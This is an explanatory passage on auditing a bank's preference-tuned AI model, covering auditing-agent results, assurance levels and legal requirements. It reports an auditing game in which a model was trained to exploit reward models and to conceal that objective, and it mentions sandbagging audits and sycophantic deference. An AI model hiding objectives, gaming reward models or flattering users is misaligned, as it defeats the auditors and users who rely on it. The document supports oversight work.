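The best tool failed in 42% of attempts. Tools that examined a model's internal workings did worse than the best prompting tools. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late-2026 standards, so a newer model might do better.

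The averages hide large differences that matter to the bank. The agent found undue deference to users in 17 of 64 attempts when it used chat, but in 41 of 64 when it used Petri's transcripts, even though Petri did worse overall. An auditor should therefore use several methods. Models trained on example conversations were also harder to expose than models trained on documents describing the behaviour. Preference tuning uses examples too, so the bank's model may also be harder to expose.

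### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025 Anthropic ran an auditing game, in which teams of researchers searched a model for an objective that other researchers had hidden in it. The game is especially relevant to preference data because the objective was to exploit reward models. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the developers gave the model 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly. One was that they give recipes higher scores if the ingredients include chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. The developers then trained the model to hide these beliefs. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective.

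That result shows that auditors can sometimes uncover an objective that a model has learned to conceal. It can't show how much any one kind of access helps, because there were only four teams and they may have differed in skill. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which describes a later game in which one team audited ten models, warns that such games reveal useful methods and failures but don't give reliable detection rates. Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment can't show how much access to the training data helps either, because none of its tools gave the agent that data.

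There is still a good practical argument for giving auditors the data. An auditor who could search the training text for repeated claims about reward models would have an obvious place to start. Movva and colleagues found the preference against refusals in Arena's verdicts without testing a chatbot. But a dataset shows only what a model could have learned, so an auditor should use the data to decide what to test and then test the model.

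Auditors without the data can get some of the same clues from the weights. *Diff Mining* compares a tuned model's word probabilities with those of the original model and picks out the words whose probabilities changed most. For the model in Anthropic's game, these included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language in another of the false beliefs) and "AI". The bank keeps the weights from before and after tuning, so its auditor could run the same comparison and look for words such as "refund" or "sorry".

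### Writing the audit report

The auditor's report should give the sample size and the estimated error rate, as in "we checked 400 of 20,000 comparisons and estimate that 1.7% to 5.2% give the wrong guideline version". This is much more informative than "the records are generally accurate". The report should also list what the auditor asked for and didn't get. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

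The bank should have a chance to correct factual mistakes before the report is final, but not to negotiate the conclusions. Its board and regulators can receive the full report, and customers can receive a summary without confidential details.

Audit findings also go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want each one to state the conditions under which it stops being valid. For the bank, these would be the changes that already trigger revalidation.

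### Proposed schemes and who has used them

The audit described so far covers one bank's model. Most recent proposals are for the companies that build the largest models. Brundage and colleagues suggest four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which tell readers how far they can rely on an audit. The costs are their own very rough estimates:

| Level | Length and cost | Training evidence the auditor sees | What it could miss |
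|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The company's statements about training | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training logs and parts of the training data | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All training data, with detailed logs | Extremely sophisticated deception |
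| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, with logs that reveal tampering and checks on hardware | Unknown methods of evasion |

As the table shows, a supplier can pass an AAL-1 audit without the auditor seeing a single comparison. A bank that buys the supplier's finished model would need at least AAL-2 before anyone outside the supplier had examined any of the data, and even then the auditor might choose a part that contains no preferences.

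There is little experience with these levels so far. Brundage and colleagues count a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by METR, a non-profit evaluator, among the first AAL-1 audits. They also mention an outside review of OpenAI's safety work on its open-weight model gpt-oss. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year and considered AAL-4 infeasible for now.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) is closer to what an ordinary organisation needs. It provides a responsibility chart, interview questions for each person on the chart, a rubric for grading the process and its results, and a report template. The researchers tried these materials on a public agency's tool for allocating resources and interviewed six experts about them. The bank could use the interview questions, but it would still need its own tests of comparisons and reward models.

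Some American states have begun to write AI audits into law. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* describes an Illinois act that requires developers of the most advanced models to have annual independent audits. California is setting up a register of AI auditors and will bar anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. The bank has customers in California, so it should check whether its auditor needs to register. Virginia has asked a state commission to recommend a licensing system. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised on some of these bills.

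Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The promise is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The published commitments concern model safety and internal controls, so a bank shouldn't rely on these audits to learn how a supplier collected its preference data.

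### Trade secrets, independence and paperwork

Suppliers can reasonably object that an auditor who has seen their guidelines and reward signals might leak them or carry ideas to a competitor. That risk is a good reason to control how an auditor sees the data, but a poor reason to refuse all access. Companies routinely manage the same risk in mergers, where "clean teams" read confidential files in a closed environment and stay out of decisions where the information would create a conflict. An annotation contractor could similarly let the auditor read its files on its own premises and take away only the findings. Technical protection is less mature. Brundage and colleagues cite a trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in which secure hardware protected both sides' secrets, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

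Independence is harder to secure, because the organisation under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. They recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. At AAL-3, somebody other than the audited company must pay for the audit. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators.

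The people who propose audits have interests too. Brundage leads AVERI, an institute that promotes audits. The Decoder reports that its funders include an AI insurer and employees of leading AI companies. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes the institute as a think tank that isn't exactly trying to be the auditor, although it plans some pilot audits. Several of the framework's other contributors work for organisations that evaluate models. The framework's cost estimates and its case for more auditing therefore deserve outside scrutiny, though these interests don't make it wrong.

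The bank should choose an auditor that hasn't supplied annotators, the judge or advice on tuning. The fee shouldn't depend on the result, and the auditor should report to the board's audit committee instead of the head of the tuning team. The auditor, not the bank, should choose which comparisons to sample.

The most serious objection to audits is that they encourage documentation for show. Staff may fill in every field because an auditor will look, even if nobody uses the answers. Auditors may prefer checking forms to testing models because forms are easier to check. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend.

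This objection applies to any audit that only checks whether a record exists. The bank's auditor can avoid the problem by using tests that a well-written but false record would fail, such as comparing guideline versions with the platform's log or retraining RM-3. The auditor can also pick an old decision, such as the choice of β in Run 7, and ask somebody who wasn't involved to explain it from the records alone. If that person can't, the bank should fix the record. If the auditor finds a field that no one has used for any decision or check, the bank should consider dropping it.
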